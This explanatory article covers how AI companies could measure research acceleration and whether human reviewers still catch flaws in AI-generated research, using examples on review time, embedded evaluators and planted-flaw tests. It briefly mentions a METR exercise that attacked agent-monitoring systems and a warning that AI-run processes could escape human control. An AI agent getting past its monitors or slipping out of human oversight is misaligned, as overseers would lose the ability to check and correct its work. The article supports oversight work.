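Chan and colleagues describe the tests and trials as leading indicators. Whether the other metrics lead or lag depends on what they count. The leading metrics measure what AI systems can do, while the retrospective, which is the most direct measure of checking, lags and takes the most work. A company that tracked only the easy metrics could see automation coming early and still discover late that its reviewers had been missing serious flaws.

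How researchers spend their time could give an earlier hint. Suppose the research lead's team spends 100 hours a week reviewing 200 results, or half an hour on each. If a year later the team still spends 100 hours a week but receives 600 results, it has ten minutes for each. Better tools may have made up the difference, so this doesn't prove that the reviews have got worse, but the company would know to check.

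Combining metrics also helps. Chan and colleagues would be particularly worried if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while flaws in AI-generated research became more common. Either change alone might be harmless, because relying more on AI is reasonable if its work is getting better, and more flaws may do little damage if people still make the important decisions.

Companies already collect some of this information. Anthropic tests its models' research ability and surveys its staff, and it was able to give METR figures on headcount and computing power when asked. Much of that information stays private. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting systems, perhaps publishing only industry totals. The September paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues also proposes reporting duties for AI companies. These are still proposals, and ETV Bharat notes that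 the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

Companies have made more progress on embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and have access similar to an employee's. According to KSL, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them for all the leading developers in his September essay and named METR as a suitable choice. Anthropic committed to having them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. METR's 11-week assessment was a separate project that began earlier, though McCandlish called it a good illustration of why such evaluators are useful.

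The main advantage of embedded evaluators as a source of warning is speed. If agents' ability doubled every four months, the newest agents would be about 4 per cent more able than those tested when an evaluator saw the results within a week, and about 40 per cent more able after a two-month review. An embedded evaluator could also notice a problem that nobody had thought to put in a risk report.

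However, giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company will hear their warning. If the company can redact what they write, they may be able to alert its managers but not a government or the public. The evaluators and the company would need to agree, before any findings, on whom the evaluators could tell and how soon.

### Measuring speed and measuring checking

Neither way of reaching Anthropic's threshold depends on whether people can still check the research. The threshold would be the same whether the company's reviewers were catching nearly every flaw or hardly any. Yet Anthropic has warned investors that it could lose sight of some processes as Claude speeds up its work, until no person or group could easily understand and control them.

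Suppose two companies each produce 1,000 research results a month, of which 50 have a serious flaw. Reviewers at both catch 80 per cent of the flawed results and miss ten. AI then doubles each company's output, and the number of flawed results at each rises to 100. If reviewers at the first company still catch 80 per cent but those at the second now catch only 50 per cent, the first misses 20 flawed results and the second misses 50. Both companies would report an acceleration factor of 2 despite this difference.

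METR studied acceleration at Anthropic and received data suited to that question, but none of the main items it listed measures how often reviewers catch a serious flaw. Other work measures parts of the checking process. METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 exercise in which it attacked Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents to test them. Such an exercise can show whether agents might get past the monitors, but not whether someone reading a finished piece of research would notice that it was wrong.

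A company that plants flaws in its agents' research could set a threshold for the share its reviewers catch, as well as one for speed. Suppose reviewers catch 80 per cent, the company considers 60 per cent the lowest acceptable rate, and the rate falls by five points with each new generation of models. If training more reviewers or building better tools takes two generations, the company should set its alarm at 70 per cent.

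The company would also have to plant enough flaws to notice the change. A fall from 80 to 70 per cent could easily be chance with 100 flaws in each round, but that would be unlikely with 300. Planting 300 realistic flaws for every generation of models would be expensive, especially once the research became too advanced for people to design them. AI systems would then have to design the flaws, and the company would need another way to confirm that each one was real.
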